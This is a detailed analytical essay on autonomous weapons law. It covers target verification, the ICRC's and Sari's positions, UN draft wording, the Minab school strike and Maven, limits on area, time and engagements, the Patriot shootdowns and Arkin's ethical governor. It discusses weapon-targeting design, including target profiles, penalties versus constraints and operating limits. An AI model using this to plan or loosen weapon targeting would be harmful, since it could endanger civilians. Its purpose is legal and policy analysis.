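Sari divides verification into gathering information about an object, judging how reliable that information is, deciding what the object is in law (legal characterisation), and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one already assessed (individuation). Suppose a drone photographs a rocket launcher in a barn. An analyst checks that the picture was taken that morning and that the launcher is not a dummy, and a legal adviser agrees that it is a military objective. The crew that arrives at noon still has to check that it is aiming at the right barn and that the launcher is still inside.

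Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal step, but the others are well supported. The first precaution in the US military's law of war manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of information about a target. A 1958 draft of the rule required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified" as well as military. When an international tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and found none, and they did not accept the possibility that enemy forces were somewhere inside the walls as sufficient.

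The law requires attackers only to do what is feasible to verify a target, because negotiators rejected wording that would have obliged them to "ensure" the right result. What is feasible depends on factors such as the danger to the attacker's own troops and the reconnaissance available. States also differ on how certain an attacker must be. The British manual protects a possible civilian only if there is "substantial doubt", Norway's applies the test of whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France's requires "reasonable certainty". Sari considers any fixed threshold a mistake, since the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would do. A commander can adjust the threshold for each strike, but a weapon's software usually applies one that somebody set before launch, without knowing the military advantage or possible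 harm of each strike.

### Two weapons compared

Sari compares two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons to show how people and machines can share these four parts. One is based on the Harpy, the radar-seeking munition described earlier, and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images using a program trained on the target type. A pilot normally assigns a target to each SPICE-250, but Sari imagines a wider use in which the bomb searches an area for several kinds of military vehicle and selects a target from those it finds.

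| | Harpy | SPICE-250 in the imagined use |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathering information** | People compile a library of hostile radar signals; the weapon listens for signals in its area | People prepare profiles of several target types; the weapon searches with its camera |
| **Judging reliability** | People set how close a match must be; the weapon tests each signal | The same, but the weapon tests learned visual features |
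| **Legal characterisation** | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon adjusts its own profiles |
| **Individuation** | The weapon, when it confirms a signal | The weapon, which also ranks the candidates and tracks its choice until impact |

The Harpy looks for the feature that defines its target category, the signal of a hostile radar. The SPICE-250 relies on visual features as a proxy for the legally relevant facts, so correct targeting depends more on how well those features match the facts. Its manufacturer, Rafael, lets users decide whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another one. Users can therefore change how much of the targeting decision is left to the weapon without altering the weapon itself.

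The weakest part of this scheme is the part of the reliability check that the weapon does itself. A match score measures how closely a signal resembles a stored one, so a decoy that copies a hostile radar could score perfectly. Sari says that judging the credibility of intelligence is hard to automate at headquarters, and it is probably no easier when the intelligence comes from the weapon's own receiver.

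### Can people finish before activation?

The ICRC holds that the people who activate an autonomous weapon must determine beforehand that its strikes would be lawful. It treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, and points out that a 1996 treaty on mines similarly applies rules about attacks from the moment somebody lays the mine. In its view, only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and by definition no person intervenes after activation. Since those activating the weapon don't know what will trigger it, they must satisfy themselves that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for any changes they could reasonably foresee. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

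Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object struck, and at activation there isn't one yet. The operator can characterise hostile radars as a class, but cannot confirm that a particular emitter belongs to it. If people had to complete every legal determination before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since the ICRC would ban only some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

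Sari rejects the premise that only people may make legal determinations. Article 57 specifies who owes the duty but not what tools they may use. The ICRC accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but comparing a signal with a profile is part of verification, so Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical tasks from the legal ones.

The ICRC has a better answer to this than Sari acknowledges. If everything that could trigger a weapon in a given area is a lawful target, the user need not know in advance which object it will hit. A crew that switches on a ship's defensive gun in empty sea as missiles approach has arguably done everything feasible. But this answer fails if even one unexpected object could trigger the weapon, so it is much less useful near a town.

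In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari adds that the ICRC contradicts itself. In its paper, the ICRC rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance and wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible. Sari reasons that if the attack starts at activation, the machine must be collecting that information.

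This objection is weaker than it looks because the ICRC makes a partial exception for objectives that are military by nature, the only ones it would let these weapons attack. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it, so a person could keep collecting the information. That is realistic for a gun crew standing next to its weapon, but less so for a munition that has been out of radio contact for an hour.

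Sari's position and the ICRC's are closer in practice than in principle. Sari holds that the people who launch the weapon remain responsible, and that a machine may take over part of the duty only if it meets the legal standard that applies to them. They would have to know beforehand how well it performs on the objects it is likely to encounter, which is much of what the ICRC asks them to assess. Both also hold that attackers may have to use a method with more human involvement if it is feasible and would protect civilians better.

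If a user cannot vouch for every possible strike but has good reason to trust the weapon to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, the ICRC would forbid the launch, while Sari could allow it. Sari would even let a machine take over all four parts if it met the required level of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

The UN expert group's June 2026 draft called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must be accountable for the assessment or that a person must carry it out. Sari urged the group to make clear that it meant the first.

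### When the proportionality judgement falls due

To weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a person must know what the weapon is about to hit and what surrounds it. Sari concludes that the rule of proportionality applies only once the weapon has picked its target. The ICRC requires the proportionality judgement before activation, for every target the weapon might pick.

Neither the ICRC nor Sari would let a commander justify a launch by averaging civilian deaths across the possible targets. Suppose an area contains ten enemy radars, nine in open country and one beside a clinic, where a strike would kill 30 civilians. A weapon that strikes one of the ten at random would kill three civilians on average, which a commander might think acceptable for a radar. The ICRC would have the commander ask whether the strike beside the clinic would be excessive and, if so, keep the weapon away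 from that radar or not launch. Sari would allow the launch, provided that a person or a system considers the clinic if the weapon selects the radar beside it. The Harpy's receiver could not do this because it detects only radar signals.

Sari sees three ways to meet the duty after activation. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person and wait for a decision, which is slow. It can make the judgement itself, which experts widely agree is beyond current systems. Or its developers can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects. This last option needs the least advanced technology but would rule out many attacks, because even an empty farmhouse near the target would stop one.

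The ICRC's reading fits the wording of the rule better. The treaty forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a commander can form an expectation about ten possible targets without knowing which one the weapon will choose. If the rule applied only after launch, there might be no one able to carry it out. Sari insists that planners are still responsible, but they can act on that responsibility only by deciding before launch how the weapon will deal with the clinic.

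The military advantage can be just as uncertain. Destroying the first radar may open a route for aircraft while destroying the last achieves nothing, and the user doesn't know in which order the weapon will find them. The ICRC accepts that commanders may judge each strike in light of a larger concerted attack, such as one on an air-defence network. Otherwise, each strike has to be justified by its own advantage.

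### "Identify", "select" and "engage"

The UN expert group has long argued about what selection means. Its members agree that engaging a target means applying force to it. They have disagreed about whether selecting a target includes identifying it, and whether a weapon must identify, select and engage targets, all without human intervention, to count as autonomous. Sari found five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates, ranging from detecting an object to determining its legal status.

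In 2019 the group agreed on "identification, selection or engagement". An August 2024 draft replaced "or" with "and". In November 2024 the wording became "identify and/or select, and engage". The chair removed "identify" in May 2025, on the understanding that "select" covered it, and restored it that December. The June 2026 draft kept all three verbs, joined by "and".

The table applies three of these versions literally to four systems.

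| | "Or" between all three | "Identify and/or select, and engage" | "And" between all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software that identifies targets for people** | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Missile fired at a target its crew has chosen** | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Weapon that finds targets and strikes those a person approves** | Included | Included | Excluded |
| **Harpy** | Included | Included | Included |

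Some states wanted "and" because they feared that a looser wording would restrict weapons they already use lawfully. At a session in 2025 they cited the 2019 conclusion in support, although it says "or". Other states worried about the third row, where a person approves every target the machine proposes. If that approval takes the weapon outside the definition, a government could avoid the rules by having someone approve targets without assessing them.

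Sari would return to "select and engage", reading "select" to include identification, and would keep the draft's clause excluding weapons whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets". Sari thinks this also deals with token human approval. That is doubtful, because a person who only clicks a button to approve could be said to determine each target. The loophole would then depend on the word "determine" instead of on a conjunction, and states would still have to specify how much thought an approval requires.

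### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites an Iranian count of at least 168 dead, most of them schoolchildren. Other reports put the number of children killed at about 120. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran without providing evidence. The Washington Post later reported that the school was on an American target list.

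*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that gives the fullest account of the cause. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike.

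Maven, the AI system at issue, is decision-support software supplied by the American company Palantir. According to Sari, the Pentagon programme behind it detects and classifies objects in video, satellite images and other intelligence, and marks them for human analysts. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

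Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

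Sari counts cruise missiles that fly to preset coordinates among the weapons that do not select their own targets. The strike is therefore not an example of an autonomous weapon selecting a school as its target.

If the press accounts are right, the missiles may have hit exactly what planners had listed, and verification failed earlier, when staff gathered the information and judged its reliability. Being on an approved list doesn't make an object a military objective. The British manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves out. The Danish and Norwegian manuals also require attackers to keep reassessing a listed target until they strike it.

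The reported staffing cuts also raise the question of whether "feasible" depends on the number of analysts available. If it does, a government could reduce its duty by dismissing some of them. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp's view that states must build up as much capacity to gather information as their resources allow, which would rule this out.

A Harpy sent after a radar that has since been removed detects no signal and does not strike. But if its users concluded from last year's images that no civilians lived in the area, its receiver would not detect any who had moved in since. The ICRC's assessment before activation depends on such information, and the later check that Sari describes can correct it only if the weapon's sensors detect what has changed.

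The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek. It opened the investigation in March, and in June KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the work as in its final stages. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also delayed a related review of the intelligence.

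## Limiting where, when and for how long the system operates

The people who activate an autonomous weapon cannot check objects it has not yet found, but they can choose where it searches and when it must stop. Those limits determine much of what the weapon will encounter. If a force moved a Phalanx gun from a ship at sea to the approach path of a busy airport, its target profile would be the same, but the gun would encounter far more harmless objects that it could mistake for missiles.

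The 18 December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would prohibit some weapons "in all circumstances", including inherently indiscriminate ones. It would separately prohibit using autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". The same weapon could therefore be lawful to use over the sea but not in a town.

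In a study of existing law for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) conclude that it would most likely be unlawful to use a weapon whose behaviour and effects nobody could sufficiently foresee. They list as an open question how far in advance, and from how far away, people may make the judgements the law requires. Because so much depends on circumstances, Lopez Conte's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) catalogues realistic situations in which armed forces might use these weapons.

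### One profile in two areas

Suppose a target profile matches 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. A weapon with this profile could search a stretch of front line or a town. The numbers of vehicles below are invented.

| | Front line | Town |
|---|---|---|
| **Military vehicles present** | 50 | 5 |
| **Civilian vehicles present** | 50 | 995 |
| **Military vehicles matched, on average** | 47.5 | 4.75 |
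| **Civilian vehicles matched, on average** | 1 | 19.9 |
| **Share of matches that are military** | 98% | 19% |
| **Share of all vehicles classified correctly** | 96.5% | 98% |

At the front line, 47.5 of every 48.5 matches are military vehicles, or about 98%. In the town, 4.75 of every 24.65 are, or about 19%, so about four in five matches are mistakes. The weapon has the same error rates in both places, so the difference comes entirely from the proportion of vehicles that are military, which statisticians call the base rate.

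The bottom row shows how a test report could hide this. The share of vehicles classified correctly is higher in the town because nearly all the vehicles there are civilian and the profile correctly excludes 98% of them. A weapon that never matched any vehicle to the profile would classify 99.5% of the town's vehicles correctly.

Keeping the weapon out of the town requires no improvement to its software. To ensure that 98% of matches in the town were military by improving the profile alone, developers would have to cut the civilian match rate from 2% to about 0.01%, or one vehicle in 10,000. Testers would then have to run the profile on about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a single match to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

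The example also understates the risk of using the weapon in a town. It assumes that the error rates are the same in both places, although a town has more kinds of vehicle and more walls to block the sensor's view. It counts only the vehicles hit, but a mistaken strike in a crowded street would also endanger people nearby.

### What the UN draft and the American directive ask for

Two paragraphs of the December draft deal with operating limits. Under one of them, paragraph 7B, states should ensure that a weapon's effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". One way is by "limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale covers "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can carry out autonomously.

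Paragraph 7E adds that states should keep the weapons "to a defined perimeter" and limit their use "to military objects". The stated aim is "to minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians or damage to civilian objects". Both paragraphs use "should", and neither is in force, since the group is still revising the text.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires enough testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints, that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

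The American standard is whether the weapon does what its commander intended, so a commander who intends a very long search over a very large area can satisfy it. Under the UN draft, the people responsible must be able to anticipate the effects, which becomes harder as the area and the time grow. However, the American rule specifies what the weapon must do when it reaches a limit, and 7B and 7E don't.

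Neither text sets a numerical limit. This is reasonable because an area that would be reckless near a motorway may be harmless in mid-ocean, so any single maximum would be too strict in one place or too lax in the other. But without a number, a government can call almost any area "defined". Somebody also has to turn an intention into coordinates and a time setting before the weapon can use it.

### Area, duration, target types and number of engagements

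The average number of mistaken matches equals the number of civilian objects the weapon examines multiplied by the chance that each one matches. Limits on area and duration reduce how many objects it examines. A shorter list of target types reduces the chance that each one matches. A cap on engagements changes neither figure, but it limits how many mistakes the weapon can act on.

Limiting the search area reduces uncertainty about what is in it. Suppose all five military vehicles in the town stand in a depot, along with 20 civilian vehicles. If the weapon searches only the depot, it will match 4.75 military vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones on average, and the military share of matches rises from 19% to 92%. But planners have to know about the depot to draw that boundary, and with that knowledge they might be able to use an ordinary weapon. A small area also makes less use of the weapon's ability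 to find targets nobody has located, and an enemy who works out where the boundary is can stay outside it.

The boundary must allow for the warhead's damage radius and for navigation errors. A munition can hit a vehicle just inside the boundary and damage a house just outside it, so the area it searches has to be smaller than the area people have checked for civilians. If the enemy jams or falsifies satellite positioning signals, the weapon may cross the boundary without detecting the error.

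Limiting how long the system operates reduces uncertainty about what has changed in the area. Suppose no civilian vehicles are near the depot at activation, but ten an hour then drive past, each with an independent 2% chance of being mistaken for a target. The chance of at least one mistaken match is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, after one hour, and 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%, after eight. It makes sense to count this time from the last reliable look at the area instead of from the launch, because a munition that flies for only ten minutes but relies on a week-old photograph is exposed to a week of changes.

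Limiting a munition to short flights reduces its effectiveness most against targets that can wait. A radar crew that expects the munition to run out of time can keep its radar off until then. A force that wants continuous coverage has to launch one munition after another and check the area again before each launch.

Long operation can also make the system itself less reliable. In February 1991 an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that a small timing error in the software had grown over the more than 100 hours the battery had been running. Days before the attack, the Army had warned users that very long run times could cause problems, but it had not specified how many hours would be too long.

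A limit on target types reduces uncertainty about what will match. If a weapon carries four profiles, each of which matches a different 2% of civilian vehicles by chance, it will match 8% of them, or about 80 vehicles in the town, compared with 20 for a single profile. The limit also prevents the weapon from attacking lawful targets that are not on the list, such as an ordinary lorry carrying ammunition.

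A cap on the number of engagements limits how many mistakes a weapon can make, but it doesn't make the weapon more accurate. In the town, each engagement still has about an 81% chance of being a mistake, but the weapon makes between two and three mistakes on average with a cap of three, compared with about 20 without a cap. The cap also reduces uncertainty about the total harm, and it matters most when errors repeat. If the profile matches a make of van that is common locally, an uncapped weapon with enough ammunition may hit one van after another. A cap would force it to stop, giving somebody a chance to look at what it has hit.

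Caps are hardest to accept in defence. If a ship's gun may engage only four missiles and the enemy fires five, the fifth could kill the crew. A cap of one adds no restriction to a munition that destroys itself on impact, and it achieves little if a force launches a hundred munitions at once. The limit then has to apply to the whole group. The draft's phrase "scale of the operation" suggests a group total, though it would help if the text specified one.

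Commanders can often loosen one of these limits if they tighten another. A munition might reasonably search empty desert for hours, but only for minutes near a road. To set limits this way, commanders have to estimate who is in the area, and a limit based on a bad estimate will seem safer than it is.

### After the weapon is active

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that people can decide to use force further in advance with an autonomous weapon than with a traditional one, because the weapon's surroundings partly trigger it. Their decision relies on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the attack, and those assumptions can stop being true while the weapon is in the air.

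In the front-line example, if fighting elsewhere drives 950 more civilian vehicles onto the road, the weapon matches an average of 20 civilian vehicles instead of one, and the military share falls from 98% to 70%. If civilian traffic stays the same but the enemy notices the munition and withdraws 45 of its 50 vehicles, the military share falls to 83%. If both happen, it falls to 19%, and the front line becomes as unsuitable for the weapon as the town.

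Opponents can leave the search area, put decoys in it, or drive captured civilian lorries to avoid matching the target profile. Leaving takes the least effort and is the easiest for planners to overlook, because nothing new appears in the area.

Headquarters may learn about the refugees within minutes but be unable to recall the weapon if the enemy is jamming the radio link or the weapon has flown out of range. The American requirement to stop or obtain operator input then leaves stopping as the only option. The weapon can stop by itself only when its own instruments show that it has reached a limit. Its clock can show that time has run out, and its navigation equipment can show that it has crossed the boundary, but neither can detect refugees filling a road.

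Limits on time and area are substitutes for the condition people care about, which is that few civilians are present. They are useful because a machine can measure them, but they protect civilians only if people set them tightly enough for that condition to hold until the weapon stops. Unreliable communications are an argument for a shorter time limit, although they are also one of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous weapon.

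Changes also build up more slowly, from one mission to the next. The Department of Defense requires the services to monitor whether changes to a weapon's design or operating environment call for new testing. This monitoring helps when commanders take a weapon to a different region from the one where developers tested it, but it can't help after launch.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. SAE International, the engineering society that wrote the standard vocabulary for driving automation, includes in this domain restrictions on place, time of day and environment, as well as the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For example, a robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow.

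The term is useful because designers who apply it must write down where they do not vouch for the system. Under SAE's scheme, a car that drives itself without relying on a human to take over must be able to reach a safer state, usually by pulling over, when it is about to leave its domain. Less automated systems ask the driver to take over. The American rule that weapons must stop or ask the operator is similar. The Department's ethical principles for AI also call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. A domain for a loitering munition could list terrain, weather, jamming and the density of civilian traffic.

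Most weapons, though, have no close equivalent to pulling over. A munition in flight has to come down somewhere, and a defensive gun that switches itself off during an attack may get its crew killed.

An enemy who discovers that a weapon may not operate in towns has a reason to move into one, so the limit itself changes where the targets are. The law forbids armed forces to use civilians as shields, but planners can't assume that every opponent will obey it. Self-driving cars don't have this problem, because snow and other road conditions don't change in response to the software's weaknesses.

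A weapon would be unable to check some of the conditions that define its operating domain. Its limits depend on who is present as well as on how many people there are, and its sensors may be unable to distinguish a farmer's lorry from an army's. A self-driving car can look up which street it is on and detect rain, and it never needs to establish anyone's legal status because it has to avoid every pedestrian.

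Armed forces also have much less evidence for setting these limits than robotaxi companies do. A robotaxi company can observe its cars on the same streets for millions of miles before it extends the service. Armed forces seldom fight under the same conditions twice, and their exercises have cooperative aircraft and no real enemy.

Finally, a commander can have more to lose by not using a system than a taxi company, which loses some fares when it suspends its service in a blizzard. A commander whose troops are under attack, and who has no better weapon, may decide to use the system outside the conditions it was designed for. American commanders faced a version of this problem in Iraq in 2003.

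### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq it shot down two allied jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

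The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent the object an identification query but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed both men aboard the Tornado.

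The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of which concern the target profile and the assumptions behind it. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a failure to answer the query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. By that standard, the list of target types was too long for the place where the system was operating.

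The missing reply is an example of a proxy that fails unnoticed. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft that cannot identify themselves. They flew the approach at the published speed and height, but whoever wrote the approach procedure had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

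The battery could have used a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq carried, but nobody had loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought this might explain the missing code. The limited contact also left the crew with poor information about the aircraft around them. The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means cut off from the wider network, with people still at the controls.

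The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats more than on false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules of engagement. The British board did not dispute that the crew followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

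On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary of its inquiry. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches.

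Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries of the same type may share weaknesses and the centre that confirmed the track had already heard from one of them. The summary does not explain how anyone mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could check again before the system fired. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. On this account, the extra safeguard failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. According to Central Command's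 summary, the centre ordered the launch, and the public record does not reconcile the two versions.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at the whole campaign. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one, and noted that some 60 Patriot units might have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to occur at least once.

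This is the town example on a much larger scale. Patriot units shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 engagements Hawley counts, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for these conditions. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders facing a nuclear attack would accept a great deal of risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more cluttered and Hawley considers mistaken identifications much more likely. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, crews had guidance not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after Patriot engaged Scuds in 1991,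 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step.

Accounts differ on how much the crews were to blame. A later Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case, but Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Ding (2024) argues that decisions about software development by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk of such accidents, both here and in the case of USS Vincennes. The British findings partly support this, since nobody in the battery had written the missile criteria. But the missing code and the approach route were planning failures in the theatre, and better software would not have loaded the code.

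A similar mistake happened on 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack on an American carrier group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook one of the group's own jets for another of the anti-ship cruise missiles fired at them.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Patriot's identification equipment, giving its operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors are an area limit on the aircraft instead of the weapon. The Army changed its training so that crews practise questioning the system's classifications, though Hawley still considers the training too short.

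The immediate response in 2003 was much stricter. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively put the units out of action, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for them to request permission. The units did not fire again during the invasion and, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came.

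## Limiting what the system may do: force, refusal and shutdown

The Air Force's order to the Patriot units in April 2003 barred them from firing without permission but did not change where they searched or what they looked for. Designers can also write such limits into a weapon's software, as either penalties or constraints.

A penalty, such as one for civilian harm, lowers an action's score, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. A constraint removes the action from the choices before the software compares scores. Suppose action A gains 100 but damages a protected building, while action B gains 30 and damages nothing. If the damage carries a penalty of 50, the software still chooses A, which scores 50 to B's 30. If a constraint rules out damaging protected buildings, the software can choose only B.

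| | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Damage costs 80** | 20 | 30 | B |
| **Damage costs 80, and A's gain rises to 120** | 40 | 30 | A |
| **Constraint against damage** | Removed | 30 | B |
| **Constraint, and A's gain rises to 120** | Removed | 30 | B |

A designer who set the penalty at 80, expecting a gain of 100, got the intended behaviour. When someone else later raised the target's value, the weapon switched to A, even though the penalty had not changed. Under the constraint, the weapon's choice does not depend on the target's value.

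Constraints also have faults. Sensors give only probabilities, so in practice the rule becomes something like "no action with more than a 2% chance of damaging the building". The software then treats a 1.9% chance the same as a 0.1% chance, and would accept the higher risk for a trivial gain. Designers can avoid this by applying the constraint first and then penalizing any remaining risk. They also have to keep "hold fire" among the available actions, since the constraint may rule out all the others.

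Governments use both methods when they buy weapons. In *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) rate a robot green, amber or red on each ethical criterion. Red ratings never rule a robot out, however many there are, but each one increases the justification the buyer needs. They contrast this with the legal review of a new weapon, which must give a clear answer on whether the law prohibits its use in some or all circumstances.

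### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for building constraints into a weapon is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed with colleagues between 2007 and 2009. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe speed. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes Arkin describing the first version as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

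Arkin starts with every response the robot could make, including moving, waiting, reporting and firing. Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) explains that Arkin then adds constraints that divide the potentially lethal responses into permissible and impermissible ones. A governor sits between the program that proposes actions and the actuators that carry them out. If the program proposes an impermissible lethal response, the governor replaces it with a non-lethal one and reports which constraint ruled it out.

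Constraints are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, and Communications of the ACM describes them as "human-generated", meaning that people must have ordered the robot to attack that kind of target. Lethal force must violate no prohibition and satisfy at least one obligation.

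| | At least one obligation applies | No obligation applies |
|---|---|---|
| **No prohibition applies** | Force allowed, if it is also proportionate | Force withheld |
| **Any prohibition applies** | Force withheld | Force withheld |

The system keeps the laws of war in permanent storage, and two people must approve any change to them. It keeps the rules for a particular mission in temporary storage.

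Arkin's group tried the governor in simulations of an uncrewed aircraft whose control program proposed attacking every enemy it recognised. In one, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor withheld force because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark and a prohibition covered attacks near such places. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found that it was obliged to attack the convoy and that no prohibition prevented this, so it searched for an attack that would spare both buildings. The attack it chose might still have killed the people in the taxi.

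The design has two advantages over a single program that weighs everything together. Apart from choosing how to carry out an attack, the governor can only block lethal actions, so it should never start an attack that the rest of the software had not proposed. Reviewers can also read the prohibitions one at a time. But commanders who trust a safeguard may use the weapon in places where they would otherwise have held back. Article 36 has the same concern about profiles that describe what a weapon should spare.

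### Terms the machine must recognise

A coded prohibition on attacking hospitals protects a hospital only if the software has concluded that one is there, whereas a treaty protects it whether or not the attacker has noticed it. Arkin's algorithm includes a branch for people who have surrendered or been wounded, which makes the robot hold fire and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner. That branch is easy to write, but it has no effect until something recognises the surrender. Arkin's group stated as a major assumption that machines would eventually distinguish targets from civilians accurately and report how certain they were.

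The cemetery simulation came out well partly by luck. The prohibition that stopped the attack applied to the location, so it would not have protected the same people if they had gathered around a grave in an open field.

The governor was meant to add a mandatory second check before the robot used lethal force. That check is only partly independent, because the governor relies on the same perception software as the program it checks. If that software labels a school bus as a troop carrier, both will use the wrong label, much as two Patriot batteries made the same mistake about one jet.

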